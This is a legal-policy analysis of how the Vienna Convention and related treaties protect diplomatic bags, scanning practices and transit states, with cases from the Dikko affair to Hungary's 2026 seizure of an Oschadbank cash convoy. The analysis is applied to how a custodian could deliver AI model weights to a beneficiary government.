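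On its way home the truck stopped in Bonn, where the West Germans also refused to treat it as a bag, because it had an engine and could move by itself. This was a better argument than the Swiss one, since the VCDR sets no weight limit but does describe a bag as consisting of packages. At the Soviet embassy, staff unloaded more than 200 crates and stamped each as a separate diplomatic bag. The truck was inspected on embassy grounds and then went on to Moscow.

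Stamping the crates gave the Soviets a much stronger claim to protection for the same cargo. A beneficiary that wanted to bring computers home along with the weights should likewise mark every crate rather than rely on a seal on the truck's doors.

In March 2000, Zimbabwean officials impounded a seven-tonne shipment for the British embassy in Harare on a Saturday and forced it open the following Wednesday. Peter Hain, a British Foreign Office minister, said they had seized it at gunpoint. IRIN's *Southern Africa* (2000), a United Nations news bulletin, reported that the officials found equipment for protecting the embassy's communications and tools for installing it.

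To justify their actions, Zimbabwean officials claimed a right to open unusually large diplomatic packages. According to The Irish Times' *Britain recalls its envoy in new dispute with Zimbabwe*, the foreign minister said there were reasonable grounds for suspicion and that Britain had refused to declare the contents as international law required. The head of the customs department accused Britain of making a false declaration and said the goods were not for diplomatic use.

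None of this is a good defense under Article 27, which has no exception for size or suspicion and does not require the sending state to list a bag's contents. The contents also turned out to be the kind of items diplomatic bags are meant to carry. Britain called the opening a grave breach of the VCDR, summoned Zimbabwe's high commissioner for a five-minute meeting, and recalled its own high commissioner from Harare for consultations.

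Britain was clearly in the right, but Zimbabwean officials had already had the shipment for four days and had seen the equipment meant to keep the embassy's communications private. A cautious embassy would probably not have installed it after that.

### Smuggling

According to Nelson, drug smuggling is the most widespread abuse of the bag, and she also mentions art treasures and firearms. Her main example shows that police can sometimes catch a smuggler without breaking the ban on opening the bag. In May 1985 Ludovicus Vastenavondt, an official at the Belgian embassy in New Delhi, flew to New York with 22 pounds of heroin in a diplomatic bag. He took it to a hotel and gave it to an undercover agent of the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration. The police arrested him when he came back the next night for his fee. His claim of immunity failed because he had no diplomatic post in the United States.

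In July 2020 customs officers at Thiruvananthapuram airport in the Indian state of Kerala found about 30 kilograms of gold in a consignment addressed to the consulate of the United Arab Emirates. They opened it with a representative of the consulate present. Indian officials then disagreed publicly about whether the consignment was diplomatic baggage. The agency that investigated the smuggling said it was, while a junior foreign minister insisted that it was not. The classification made little difference to whether the opening was lawful, because a sending state can always agree to open its own bag, and the law on consular bags lets the authorities ask it to.

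Other smugglers fake the marks. In August 2025, customs officers in Mumbai stopped a passenger from Bangkok who said he was carrying confidential diplomatic cargo linked to national security. His bag contained almost 15 kilograms of suspected marijuana, in envelopes with the insignia of India's foreign ministry and fake ministry security tape, according to News On AIR's *Mumbai Customs Seize ₹14.73 Cr Worth of Hydroponic Weed* (2025). The Week's *Man held at Mumbai airport with marijuana worth Rs 14.73 cr* (2025) also describes the forged "top secret mission" reports he carried and the criminal case against him.

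The Mumbai passenger never had a diplomatic bag, so the officers broke no rule. But forgeries give honest officials a reason to doubt genuine labels, particularly on an unusual package with a courier they have never seen. A beneficiary could reduce this risk by telling the host's foreign ministry in advance which marks and documents to expect, if it trusts the ministry with that information.

### France, Algeria and the airport passes

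A government can obstruct a bag without touching it. Algeria's ambassador to the United Nations, Amar Bendjama (2025), described such a case to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 14 August 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Algeria*. By his account, on July 23, 2025, France canceled the passes that let Algerian embassy staff enter restricted areas of French airports to hand over and collect diplomatic bags. He wrote that France gave no warning, promised to put matters right when Algeria complained, and then extended the measure to Algerian consulates.

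Algeria summoned the head of the French embassy and, citing reciprocity, withdrew the embassy's access passes, according to Algeria's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2025). France offered a temporary procedure for handling the bags. Algeria rejected it on August 11 as discriminatory and contrary to the treaties, according to *Algeria* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Dispatch Risk.

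Algeria's strongest argument is that France discriminated against it. By Algeria's account, other countries' embassies kept their passes, and Article 47 of the VCDR forbids a receiving state to discriminate between states. Algeria also relied on a mission's right to collect a bag "directly and freely" from the captain of an aircraft. This argument is good for incoming bags but weaker for outgoing ones, because the treaty mentions only taking possession of a bag. Algeria had to cite the International Law Commission for the view that the same rule covers handing one over. France could also reply that the VCDR does not mention permanent passes, and that an escort to the aircraft would be enough.

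AI weights would leave the host state in an outgoing bag, and the treaty's wording is less helpful for outgoing bags than for incoming ones. A host that wanted to delay the weights could use administrative pretexts, such as an expired airport pass for the courier or a backlog at the office that issues new ones. The beneficiary should get a written promise of access to the aircraft in advance and have a second route out, such as across a land border.

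### What a wronged state can do

The remedies are much the same whether a state has abused its own bag or opened another state's. The mildest is a protest, usually to an ambassador summoned by the foreign ministry. After an abuse, the receiving state can also expel diplomats, limit the size of the embassy, or ask the sending state to waive its diplomats' immunity so that they can face trial. Britain's Foreign Affairs Committee wanted states to expel people more readily, and Higgins complained that governments tended to save their remedies for espionage.

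A state can respond to the opening of its bag by recalling its ambassador or by restricting the other state's bags in the same way, as Algeria did with the passes. Either side can break off relations. On the usual view, a receiving state cannot use the other side's abuse as grounds for declaring the treaty void. Under general treaty law, a fundamental breach can release the injured party from its obligations, but Higgins argues that the VCDR's drafting history and its own remedies rule this out. Brittan similarly told the Commons during the Dikko affair that abuse by others did not release Britain from the treaty.

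Each of these remedies also hurts the state that uses it. Britain expelled two Nigerians, and Nigeria expelled two British diplomats in return. During the debates, one member of Parliament pointed out that Britain traded almost as much with Nigeria as with the rest of Africa combined. Howe answered a call to abandon the rules on bags by citing the more than five million British citizens abroad. A small beneficiary facing a large host state would have even more reason to hesitate.

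The remedies are also available only to governments, and they come too late to prevent copying. A custodian has no ambassador to recall and no foreign diplomats to expel, so if the host opened the beneficiary's bag, the custodian could do little beyond publicizing the fact and sending another copy. Expulsions can punish the host but can't undo the copying. Zimbabwe's inspection of the British equipment led to a protest and the recall of a high commissioner, and a government that wanted a valuable AI model might well think it worth those consequences.

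### The cases nobody detected

These incidents do not show how often states abuse diplomatic bags. Nelson considers the extent of illegal use difficult, if not impossible, to determine because the bags are confidential. She reports that the U.S. Department of State alone received 52,914 bags from its missions and sent out 42,446 between April and December 1987. There is no comparable count of abuses from which to calculate a rate.

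The Foreign Affairs Committee counted 546 occasions between 1974 and mid-1984 on which people in Britain avoided arrest or prosecution for serious alleged offenses because of diplomatic immunity. These cases could be counted because the police had a suspect and an alleged crime. When a diplomat smuggles something in a bag that nobody opens, the police usually have neither, so the smuggling doesn't appear in the statistics.

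The known cases are also unrepresentative. A witness called the police about Dikko, Louk moaned, the Soviet truck weighed nine tons, and Vastenavondt gave his heroin to a federal agent. A small drive makes no noise, so these cases are weak evidence of how likely one is to be caught. The record of openings is biased in the same way. Zimbabwe forced open the British shipment and defended doing so in public, but an intelligence service that opened a bag secretly would try to leave no sign.

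## What governments say and do about scanning and opening

Airport officials can X-ray a diplomatic bag to look for a weapon without breaking its seals. Article 27 forbids them to open or detain the bag, but the diplomats who negotiated the article in 1961 were not thinking of scanners. Governments have since had to decide for themselves, and they disagree about whether a scan counts as opening the bag.

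### How many countries scan

The best count comes from *What's in a Bag?*, an essay in the online law journal Just Security that compares the policies of 55 countries. Of these, 28 do not scan diplomatic bags, 21 scan every bag, and 6 are more flexible. Some of these six leave scanning to private companies unconnected to the government, and others skip the scan if the sending state provides a written list of the contents. Britain scans only if officials have very strong grounds for suspecting abuse. The Netherlands exempts unaccompanied bags from scanning if an accredited member of the mission collects them in person.

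These numbers are not very reliable. The survey data are on file with the author, so readers cannot check which countries are in which group. The survey also leaves out well over a hundred parties to the VCDR, enough to reverse a lead of seven. Customs officers may ignore their government's stated policy, and Just Security suspects that most countries are flexible in practice.

The United States opposes X-raying diplomatic bags but inspects "diplomatic cargo", which seems to be a broader term that includes ordinary freight for an embassy. *Diplomatic Cargo Shipments And Inspections*, a U.S. Department of State notice to foreign missions, described a steady rise in inspections at ports of entry since September 2001, often of shipments picked at random, and mentioned the cost of moving cargo to an X-ray machine.

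More importantly for AI weights, the survey covers unaccompanied bags entering a country, while the weights would be leaving one. Just Security notes that governments more widely accept scanning outgoing bags, because it protects aircraft. A beneficiary should therefore be ready for a scan at the departure airport even if the host doesn't scan incoming bags.

### The case against scanning

The United States holds that X-raying a diplomatic bag leaves the seal unbroken but is still "the modern-day electronic equivalent of 'opening' a pouch", as quoted by Just Security. Canada's Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade likewise called scanning a "constructive opening" in *Canadian Policy and Practice on the Screening of Diplomatic Bags* (2011), meaning that the law should treat it as an opening even though nobody has physically opened the bag.

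The best argument for this view is that the sending state cannot tell how much a foreign machine reveals. In the 1980s Australia warned the International Law Commission that better technology might make some of a bag's contents readable. Australia seems to have been right. The legal commentator Christian Oelfke, quoted in Just Security, writes that the metal in printing ink lets the latest X-ray equipment read at least some pages inside a closed bag. A picture too coarse to show writing might still reveal something about an embassy's cipher equipment, which worried the United States in 1988.

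France made a more legalistic objection, telling the International Law Commission that a scan could lead only to opening the bag or sending it back, and that both would breach Article 27. This argument is overstated, because a government that saw a pistol on the screen could still complain to the ambassador or expel the diplomat responsible, and the airline could refuse to carry the package.

Refusing scans delays deliveries. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Courier Duties* (2005), a courier must call the embassy for help if local officials insist on X-raying a pouch. If the officials persist, the courier must abandon the stop and either continue to the next one or return the pouch to its origin. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2004) also required missions to report every attempt to X-ray a pouch. Canada complained that it could not send bags through certain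 airports, which caused it serious operational difficulties.

### The case for a limited scan

Italy told every embassy in Rome that existing law allowed it to scan diplomatic bags. In its comments to the International Law Commission, it added that the equipment must not allow anyone to read the correspondence inside. The Netherlands was willing to accept X-rays and sniffer dogs on similar terms. A courier could at most refuse the examination, and might then have to find another route.

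Britain made the most careful proposal. Officials could examine a bag only if they had good reason to suspect that particular bag, and they would have to let a representative of the sending state watch. If that state objected, it could have the bag back unexamined. Britain ruled out routine scanning and any scan that would reveal the contents of communications.

The strongest reason for scanning is aircraft safety. A bomb could kill everyone on board, and a scan can check for one without anyone reading the letters in the bag. Austria argued that airlines did not have to bear the risk of carrying unexamined bags. Switzerland thought it "illusory" to expect a captain to accept one, and thought that using a metal detector did not breach the VCDR.

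However, all of this depends on trusting the scanner. Belgium questioned whether any safeguard could keep up with increasingly sophisticated equipment. The British conditions partly solve the problem, because an embassy that distrusts the scanner can take its bag home. But Britain also wanted a specific reason for each scan, so the 21 countries in the survey that scan every bag do not meet its conditions.

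### What the treaty allows

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the interpreter of a treaty starts with the ordinary meaning of its words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Later practice also counts if it establishes that the parties agree on an interpretation.

The ordinary meaning of "opened" favors scanning, because a bag is still closed after it has been X-rayed. The American reply is in effect that "opened" now covers more than it did in 1961. The International Court of Justice has accepted, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, that states sometimes choose treaty terms whose meaning can evolve. But Georg Nolte, a judge on that court, has written that technical developments do not by themselves change what a treaty rule means. Anyone who argues that "opened" includes X-rays therefore needs another reason, and the obvious place to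 look is the rule's purpose.

If the bag is protected to keep everything in it secret, as Bulgaria believed, any image of the contents defeats that purpose. If the purpose is to protect communications, an image that reveals nothing about them does no harm. Just Security prefers the second reading, partly because the drafters tied the rule that the bag stay closed to a more general rule that official correspondence is inviolable, and partly because governments on both sides of the scanning dispute argued about the secrecy of correspondence and said much less about the bag's other contents.

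This argument is convincing but limited. Embassies also need equipment to communicate in secret, and Just Security accepts that the rule may plausibly protect cipher machines as well as letters. If it does, far fewer scans would be harmless.

The ban on detaining bags gets less attention, but it also limits scanning. Although sending a bag along a conveyor belt hardly detains it, leaving it in a shed overnight until a machine is free surely does.

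Later practice doesn't settle the question. When Australia challenged Japanese whaling, it cited International Whaling Commission resolutions as evidence of how to read the whaling treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument because many of the resolutions lacked the support of all the parties, particularly Japan's. Countries also disagree about scanning, with 28 on one side and 21 on the other.

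The split also makes it hard to accept Denza's view that draft article 28, with its ban on electronic examination, correctly described how practice had developed. She may be right about the direction, since Just Security also describes a recent shift against scanning. A customary rule can also survive violations, particularly if other states protest, as Australia did when another government made a preliminary decision to X-ray bags. But Italy and Britain openly argued that the law allowed scanning, rather than treating it as a violation that needed an excuse. A complete ban is not settled custom as long as many states take that position.

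Just Security concludes that a superficial scan is lawful if it can reveal only obvious abuses and leaves communications confidential. That is probably the best reading of Article 27, but an embassy official at an airport has no way to check how much the scan reveals.

### Unequal scanners

Bulgaria and Yugoslavia told the International Law Commission, much as Yankov did, that scanning would put states without advanced technology at a disadvantage. Both were worried about reciprocity. Two governments that can secretly open each other's letters have a reason to agree not to. If only one of them can read letters through a closed bag, a rule that permits scanning lets it read the other's letters while the other learns little in return.

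The legal writer Sana Sud draws the opposite conclusion from the same inequality, arguing in a passage quoted by Just Security that a minimal amount of scanning is needed to keep advanced countries and the rest in balance. Just Security adds that the most developed nations already use remote techniques that can reveal a bag's full contents, though it gives no examples. If so, a ban on scanning mainly restrains countries that have to put the bag through a visible machine.

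Bulgaria and Yugoslavia have the better argument. A poor country with a basic scanner can't see what a rich country can with a better one, so permitting scans narrows the gap only slightly, and it gives the rich country a legal excuse to scan bags with its better machine. A custodian would probably keep its vault in a technically advanced host state, which would put many beneficiaries at a disadvantage.

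### Sending the bag back

Brazil and Spain opposed scanning but wanted to extend the consular challenge to diplomatic bags, so that the sending state would have to open a suspect bag or take it back. New Zealand supported this too, but only in exceptional circumstances. The advantage of the consular challenge is that the sending state can always keep its secrets by taking the bag back.

Canada's 2011 policy prescribes much the same procedure when officials have serious reasons to suspect that a bag could be a threat. This is hard to reconcile with the United Nations' status list for the VCDR, which records that Canada does not regard as valid the reservations in which Kuwait and Libya claimed nearly the same power. Canada's policy is narrower because it applies only to possible threats, but Article 27 has no exception for threats.

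Six states made reservations of this general kind when they joined the VCDR:

| State and year | Grounds for acting | Power claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1969 | Reason to believe the bag contains something improper | Ask for it to be opened, or return it |
| Bahrain, 1971 | Serious grounds for presuming it contains illegal imports or exports | Open it |
| Libya, 1977 | Strong doubts about the contents | Ask for it to be opened, or return it |
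| Saudi Arabia, 1981 | Suspicion about the bag or a parcel in it | Ask for the parcel to be opened, or return it |
| Qatar, 1986 | Abuse caught in the act | Open it with the Qatari foreign ministry's approval |
| Qatar, 1986 | Strong suspicion of abuse | Open it with a member of the mission present, or return it if refused permission |
| North Yemen, 1986 | Serious and strong grounds for suspicion | Ask for it to be opened, or return it |

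It is unclear whether North Yemen's reservation still applies, because the country merged with South Yemen in 1990 and the United Nations now records the reservation only in a note.

Australia objected to all six. More than a dozen states objected to Bahrain's, which is the most drastic because it does not require Bahrain to ask the mission first. Britain and Japan objected only to those of Bahrain and Qatar, and Japan explained that it objected to opening bags without the sending state's consent. The Netherlands also rejected the claims of Bahrain and Qatar, but offered both a reciprocal arrangement for challenging and returning bags. These three governments seem to have cared most about consent. France was stricter, and called even North Yemen's request-and-return procedure inconsistent with the purpose of the VCDR.

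The objectors also disagree about the effect of their objections. The Netherlands says the ban on opening bags still binds Bahrain as customary law. The United States treats the VCDR as in force between itself and Bahrain "except for the provisions to which the reservations are addressed". Taken literally, that wording leaves no treaty rule between them on opening bags, so an American embassy would have to rely on customary law.

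These reservations matter to a custodian choosing a host state. Bahrain's reservation covers articles whose export is illegal, so Bahrain could ban the export of advanced weights and then claim a right to open a bag it suspected of containing them. Most other hosts could pass the same ban without gaining that claim. The United Arab Emirates and Oman, two of Bahrain's neighbors, made no reservation about bags.

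If the beneficiary has entered a reservation claiming a right to challenge other states' bags, a host could presumably challenge the beneficiary's bags in return, as Britain could have done with Libya's.

### A drive in the machine

An ordinary X-ray image shows how strongly a bag's contents absorb the rays. It would reveal a storage drive but not the data, which a solid-state drive holds as tiny electric charges. The Soviet Union worried that scanning could damage microfilm, but an airport scanner's dose should be far too small to corrupt a drive. If it did, the custodian could send another copy.

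The image would not show what the drive was for, either. Embassies presumably send home plenty of drives containing accounts and visa records. But a host that knew the custodian had just released the weights could use a scan to find which bag held them. If the embassy had printed the decryption key on paper and packed it beside the drive, the machines Oelfke describes might even reveal the key.

Delay is a more likely problem. West Germany complained to the International Law Commission that officials fairly often held up unaccompanied bags for unconvincing technical reasons. Compulsory scanning gives officials new excuses for delay, such as a broken machine or an unclear image. It also gives them a reason to take the bag out of the courier's sight, perhaps for long enough to copy the drive.

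A scan that takes a few seconds while the courier watches does little harm to an encrypted drive, but taking the drive out of the courier's sight for half an hour is much worse, even if nobody scans it. Having a private company do the scanning, as some of the flexible countries do, may keep the image away from the government, but it gives one more organization a chance to handle the drive.

The power to send a bag back threatens an outgoing delivery more than an incoming one. A rejected incoming bag returns to its home country, but the bag with the drive would return to the beneficiary's embassy in the host country. The embassy would still have the weights but could not get them out of the country, and the host would have blocked the delivery without opening the bag.

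A beneficiary that followed the American rule and refused every X-ray could end up in the same position, because its courier would have to turn around at the departure airport. If the drive is encrypted, accepting a brief scan is probably better. The beneficiary could ask the host to agree in advance that the courier may stay with the bag throughout, and that the bag won't be sent back because the scan shows a drive.

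## Transit states, missing ratifications and seizures on the way

A diplomatic bag that leaves the host state safely may still have to change planes in a country that is not a party to the agreement over the weights. Article 40 of the VCDR sets out such a country's obligations regarding other states' diplomats, couriers, bags and messages. The International Law Commission's definition of a transit state seems broad enough to include a country that the aircraft only flies over.

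### What a transit state owes

Article 40(3) requires a transit state to give diplomatic bags and couriers the same inviolability and protection that the receiving state must give them. It also covers official messages in transit, including those in code or cipher, although governments have often intercepted messages that cross their territory.

A courier must have a visa if the transit state requires one, but Article 40 does not oblige that state to issue it. When the International Law Commission drafted the rule in 1958, some members thought that states should generally let couriers pass, while others pointed out that a state may control who enters its territory. The Commission left the question open because it seldom arose. A transit state that wants to stop a delivery can therefore leave the visa application undecided without breaking the treaty.

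The visa condition applies to the courier, not the bag. Officials could put a courier without a visa on the next flight home, but they still could not open the bag. However, the bag might then spend the night in an airport storeroom with nobody from the sending state watching it. A beneficiary can avoid this problem by choosing a nonstop flight or a courier who doesn't need a visa.

Sending a diplomat instead of a courier does not help much. *Articles of Vienna Convention Having the Force of Law* (1991), the part of the treaty that Britain has written into its own law, protects diplomats in transit only while they are going to their post, returning to it or going home. Like couriers, they must also have a visa if the transit state requires one. A diplomat who detours through a third country to deliver a drive may not be protected.

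Paragraph 4 covers force majeure, an event outside the traveler's control, such as a storm that diverts the aircraft. A state where a bag arrives this way owes it the same protection as if the stop had been planned. The treaty does not mention visas for couriers who arrive by accident, but requiring one would make little sense, since they did not intend to enter the state.

The position is less clear in a transit state that has made a reservation about bags. Qatar, whose airport at Doha is a major hub, claims a right to open a bag in some circumstances, and Bahrain claims a broader one. Their reservations refer to Article 27, which covers bags sent to and from missions in their own countries. But Article 40 gives a transit state the same duties towards bags as a receiving state, so either government could argue that its reservation also covers bags changing planes. A careful beneficiary would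 therefore route the bag through another country.

### The states outside the VCDR

Gaps in the treaty's membership are a minor problem for a state's own bag. The United Nations' status list shows 193 parties, including the Holy See and Palestine. Palau and South Sudan are the only United Nations members not on it, and Taiwan and Kosovo are also absent. Singapore, another large air hub, joined only in 2005, so for most of the treaty's history a bag that changed planes there depended on unwritten law for protection.

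Of these gaps, Taiwan's is the most awkward because Taiwan makes many of the chips that run AI models and has busy airports and cables. A beneficiary could avoid Taipei fairly easily unless it was also collecting hardware there.

### Bags that belong to organizations

The gaps are much wider if the custodian is an international organization. Several governments might set one up by treaty and want to give it its own bag, so that it could deliver the weights without depending on any country's embassy. The VCDR would not protect that bag, because Article 40 covers only the bags of states.

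A 1946 convention on the privileges of the United Nations gives its couriers and bags "the same immunities and privileges as diplomatic couriers and bags". The International Law Commission notes that a 1947 convention uses the same words for the specialized agencies, which are bodies such as the World Health Organization that have formal agreements with the United Nations.

Both conventions also make the organizations' property outside a bag immune from search, confiscation and any other interference, including by executive action, wherever it is and whoever holds it. A plain box belonging to the United Nations has better protection against a customs officer than one belonging to France, because states have never agreed to give one another's property such broad immunity.

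A new custodian would not inherit these privileges. The 1946 convention is for the United Nations, and the 1947 convention covers only specialized agencies, with each state choosing which agencies it will apply it to. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is not a specialized agency, so it needed a separate agreement on privileges, which dates from 1959. The United States has never joined the 1947 convention and relies on a domestic statute that lets the president decide which organizations qualify for privileges and withdraw them later.

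The custodian would presumably sign a host agreement, a treaty with the state where it has its headquarters. The agreement could give it a diplomatic bag, a guarded building and immunity from search, but it would bind only the host state. If the bag changed planes in Dubai, the United Arab Emirates would owe the custodian nothing under that agreement.

The International Law Commission limited its 1989 draft articles to the bags of states, in line with the prevailing view in the General Assembly's legal committee. As a partial remedy, it added an optional protocol for states that wanted to extend the rules to international organizations. The protocol never became a treaty, because governments never adopted the draft articles. It would probably not have helped a custodian of AI weights anyway, because it covered only organizations "of a universal character", and a handful of governments sharing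 a model would hardly qualify.

| Instrument | Parties | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| VCDR, 1961 | 193 | States' diplomatic bags, couriers and official messages, including in transit |
| Consular convention, 1963 | About 180 | Consular bags, including in transit, subject to the right to challenge them |
| Special missions convention, 1969 | About 40 | Bags of temporary delegations |
| United Nations privileges convention, 1946 | About 160 | The United Nations' bags, couriers and other property |
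| Specialized agencies convention, 1947 | About 130 | The same, for the agencies each party has accepted |
| IAEA privileges agreement, 1959 | About 90 | The same, for the IAEA |
| A custodian's host agreement | The custodian and its host | Whatever the two agree, on the host's territory |
| ILC draft articles and protocols, 1989 | None | Would have covered all state bags and, by option, those of universal organizations |

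The special missions convention could help a beneficiary with no embassy in the host state. With the host's consent, the beneficiary could send a temporary delegation to collect the weights, and the delegation could send home its own bag. But the convention has only about 40 parties, so it is unlikely to bind every state on the route.

### Whether custom fills the gaps

A treaty binds only its parties, but a state outside it can still be bound by customary law. There is a strong case that custom protects states' own bags. Almost every government has accepted the VCDR, and in its 1980 judgment on the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice found that Iran had broken general international law as well as the treaties.

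Near-universal membership also makes custom harder to prove. When a party to the VCDR leaves a bag closed, it may be doing so only because the treaty requires it, and there are hardly any non-parties left to observe. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, after the American jurist Richard Baxter. A non-party could also accept that custom protects bags but argue that the relevant custom is the one from before 1961, which allowed challenges.

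The case is weaker for international organizations. The International Law Commission observed that rules independent of its draft might protect their bags in much the same way as states' bags. But English courts have been skeptical. In litigation over the International Tin Council in the 1980s, the judge Thomas Bingham said that, as far as he knew, the common law had never recognized such organizations as entitled to sovereign status. Courts elsewhere are divided on whether organizations have any immunity without a treaty.

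An organization also gets little help from reciprocity, because it has no territory where it could open another party's bag in return. It depends on its members to complain for it. A custodian should therefore assume that a transit state owes it only what the state has promised in writing, and should get that promise before the drive leaves, as governments do when they ship uranium.

### State property outside a bag

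Much of what governments send abroad travels as ordinary cargo. The main general treaty on such property, the United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property (2004), is not in force. According to the United Nations, it will take effect 30 days after the thirtieth state joins, and more than 20 have joined. The Dutch Treaty Database's membership table, *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property*, lists Finland as having ratified in 2014 and China as having only signed. Hungary and Argentina have not signed.

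Even if the convention came into force, it would offer little protection at a border. It covers a state's immunity from other states' courts, and its property rules restrict measures such as attachment (a court order freezing property to satisfy a claim) in connection with court proceedings, not customs inspections. When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also recorded an understanding that the text does not cover criminal proceedings, the usual basis for police seizures.

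The convention is even less useful for a state-owned company. It treats such a company as part of the state only when the company is exercising sovereign authority, and buying or selling usually doesn't count. If the beneficiary's national AI company collected the drive, a creditor could argue that it was ordinary commercial property.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also require members to let goods cross their territory without unnecessary delay, with an exception for essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled against Ukraine under that exception, after Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia. The panel checked whether there was an emergency in international relations and found that there was. A transit state worried about a powerful AI model would invoke the same exception, but it would have to show that such an emergency existed.

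### The Oschadbank convoy

On March 5, 2026, officers of Hungary's Counterterrorism Center stopped two armored vans at a rest area near Budapest and detained the seven unarmed employees on board. The vans belonged to Oschadbank, Ukraine's state savings bank, and were crossing Hungary on the way from Vienna to Ukraine. They carried $40 million, €35 million and nine kilograms of gold, worth about $82 million in all.

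The Hungarian authorities said they suspected money laundering. They held the employees for more than 24 hours and then expelled them, according to Spike's *Hungary returns a seized cash and gold shipment worth $82 million* (2026). They later returned the vans but kept the cargo. Oschadbank replied that it was moving the money under an agreement with Raiffeisen Bank in Austria and had documented the shipment under European customs procedures, according to Euromaidan Press' *Orbán’s Hungary robbed Ukraine’s state bank of $82 million* (2026). Ukraine's central bank warned of temporary difficulties in bringing in foreign cash, according to Ukrinform's *Hungary adopts special resolution on seized Oschadbank cash and gold*.

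On March 9 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government issued a decree to keep the cash and gold while the tax authority investigated their origin and purpose. Parliament, where Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority, passed a law to the same effect the next day. Gaal and Bilek (2026), in *Oil for cash?*, wrote that the decree held the assets for at least 60 days, while Spike wrote that it held them for up to 60.

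Gaal and Bilek quote two lawyers who doubted the government's case. Miklós Ligeti of the anti-corruption group Transparency International said that a real laundering investigation would have identified suspicious transfers, and that nobody had tried to hide anything about this money. Julia Pocze of the Centre for European Policy Studies objected that a government cannot create a legal basis for a seizure after carrying it out.

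Hungarian officials were fairly open about the politics. Hungary was a month from an election, and the government was accusing Ukraine of deliberately blocking Russian oil to Hungary through the Druzhba pipeline, which Ukraine said a Russian attack had damaged. On March 9 the transport minister, János Lázár, said publicly that Hungary's steps were "not independent of the closing of the pipeline". Orbán also suggested, without evidence, that the money was meant for his main opponents, the Tisza party.

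Tisza won the election in April. Hungary returned the cash and gold on May 6, 62 days after the raid. Oschadbank's representatives checked the packaging and confirmed that everything was there, as European Pravda's *Photos released of bank assets returned to Ukraine by Hungary* (2026) reported. The change of power probably explains the return, though the decree's 60 days had also almost run out. The investigation stayed open for another three months.

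On August 19 the tax authority closed the money-laundering investigation because there had been no crime. Népszava's *Aranykonvoj-ügyben bűncselekmény hiányában megszüntette a pénzmosás miatti nyomozást a NAV* (2026) quotes a statement by Oschadbank's lawyer that investigators found the banknotes and gold came from a transaction between Oschadbank and Raiffeisen. Raiffeisen had documented their origin and Oschadbank's payment for them.

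Austria, Hungary and Ukraine are parties to the VCDR, but this gave the convoy no protection. The vans carried no diplomatic bag, and the guards worked for a bank, so they were not diplomatic couriers. Immunity from foreign courts would not have helped much either, because the people who took and kept the money were police officers, tax investigators, ministers and members of parliament.

If Ukraine's embassy in Vienna had sealed the same cash in diplomatic bags, Hungary would have had no right to open or detain them. Using the bags this way would probably have been an abuse, since money for a bank's customers is not an article for official use. A drive of weights for the beneficiary's ministries has a stronger claim to travel in the bag than Oschadbank's cash did, and the beneficiary has good reason to send it that way.

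Ukraine got all its property back after two months. If the vans had carried an unencrypted drive, its return would have helped little, because Hungarian officials would have had those two months to copy it.

### The inquiry into the officials

On June 29 Hungarian prosecutors named János Hajdu, who had led the Counterterrorism Center, as a suspect over the raid, on seven counts of unlawful detention involving mistreatment of the victims. Hajdu denies the charge. Molnár (2026), in *Már öt gyanúsítottja van az aranykonvojügynek*, reported that by early October prosecutors had questioned five people as suspects.

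Telex's *Viktor Orbán was behind decision to detain Ukrainian cash couriers* (2026) describes a prosecutor's memo about who ordered the detention. In the memo, an official of the domestic intelligence agency recalls Hajdu telling an internal inquiry that the decision came from someone who could not be implicated. The official said everyone present understood this to mean Orbán.

The memo is weak evidence by itself because it records one person's memory of another's hint. Prosecutors also suspect that official of falsifying documents in the case. But Telex had already reported in June that Orbán made the decision, and in July Orbán praised Hajdu for carrying out the operation. The investigative outlet VSquare cites four people familiar with the raid who described its motives as political.

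According to Telex, one Hungarian intelligence agency gave the tip that set off the raid, acting on information from another. VSquare calls the journey a routine cash run. Regular trips give an intelligence service time to learn the route. A custodian delivering weights may make only one delivery, so it has less need for a routine. It can also tell fewer people when the delivery will happen.

The prosecutions may make other officials more careful, but they depended on Orbán losing an election. If he had won, the same officials would probably have kept their jobs, and Ukraine might still be arguing in court for its money. A beneficiary whose weights are stuck in a transit state cannot count on a change of government there.

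### Russian art in Finland

A transit state can also stop property because the law changed during the journey. In early April 2022, Finnish customs officers at the Vaalimaa crossing on the Russian border held three shipments of paintings, sculptures and antiques returning to Russian museums from exhibitions in Italy and Japan. The shipments were insured for about €42 million. The officers suspected a breach of European Union sanctions, which had banned exports of luxury goods, including works of art, to Russia since mid-March.

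Russia protested. On April 8 the European Union added an exemption for cultural goods on loan under formal cultural cooperation with Russia, and Finland's foreign ministry allowed the works to leave, ending the affair after about a week.

Finland had ratified the 2004 convention, which gives cultural property on exhibition special protection from court-ordered seizure. Even if the convention had been in force, it would not have resolved the seizure, because the officers were enforcing an export ban and no creditor was trying to collect a debt. The owners needed a permit, and they got one because European governments did not want to keep the Hermitage's paintings.

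A beneficiary of AI weights might not find the same goodwill. Governments could well restrict the movement of advanced models just when a crisis triggers a release, and a transit state in a sanctions bloc would have to apply the new rules to ordinary cargo already in transit. It could also need the other members' agreement to make an exception. The custodian should therefore seek any exemption when the states set up the arrangement, and have it cover later changes in the law.

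### Aircraft and permission to cross

A beneficiary with enough money might try to avoid foreign airports by sending a government plane. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, a state aircraft may not fly over or land in another country without its permission. The term covers aircraft used in military, customs and police services. Each country on the route can therefore refuse the flight without giving a reason or touching the bag.

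In July 2013 several European governments refused or delayed passage for the plane carrying Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, home from Moscow because they suspected that the American whistleblower Edward Snowden was on board. The plane landed in Vienna and stayed overnight. Governments could block a courier carrying AI weights on a drive mid-journey at least as easily.

Customary law generally protects military aircraft on an authorized visit from search and seizure. The 2004 convention does not change this, because Article 3 preserves whatever immunities states already have for their aircraft, according to the text in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official gazette. This protection helps while the drive stays on board, but much less once someone unloads it.

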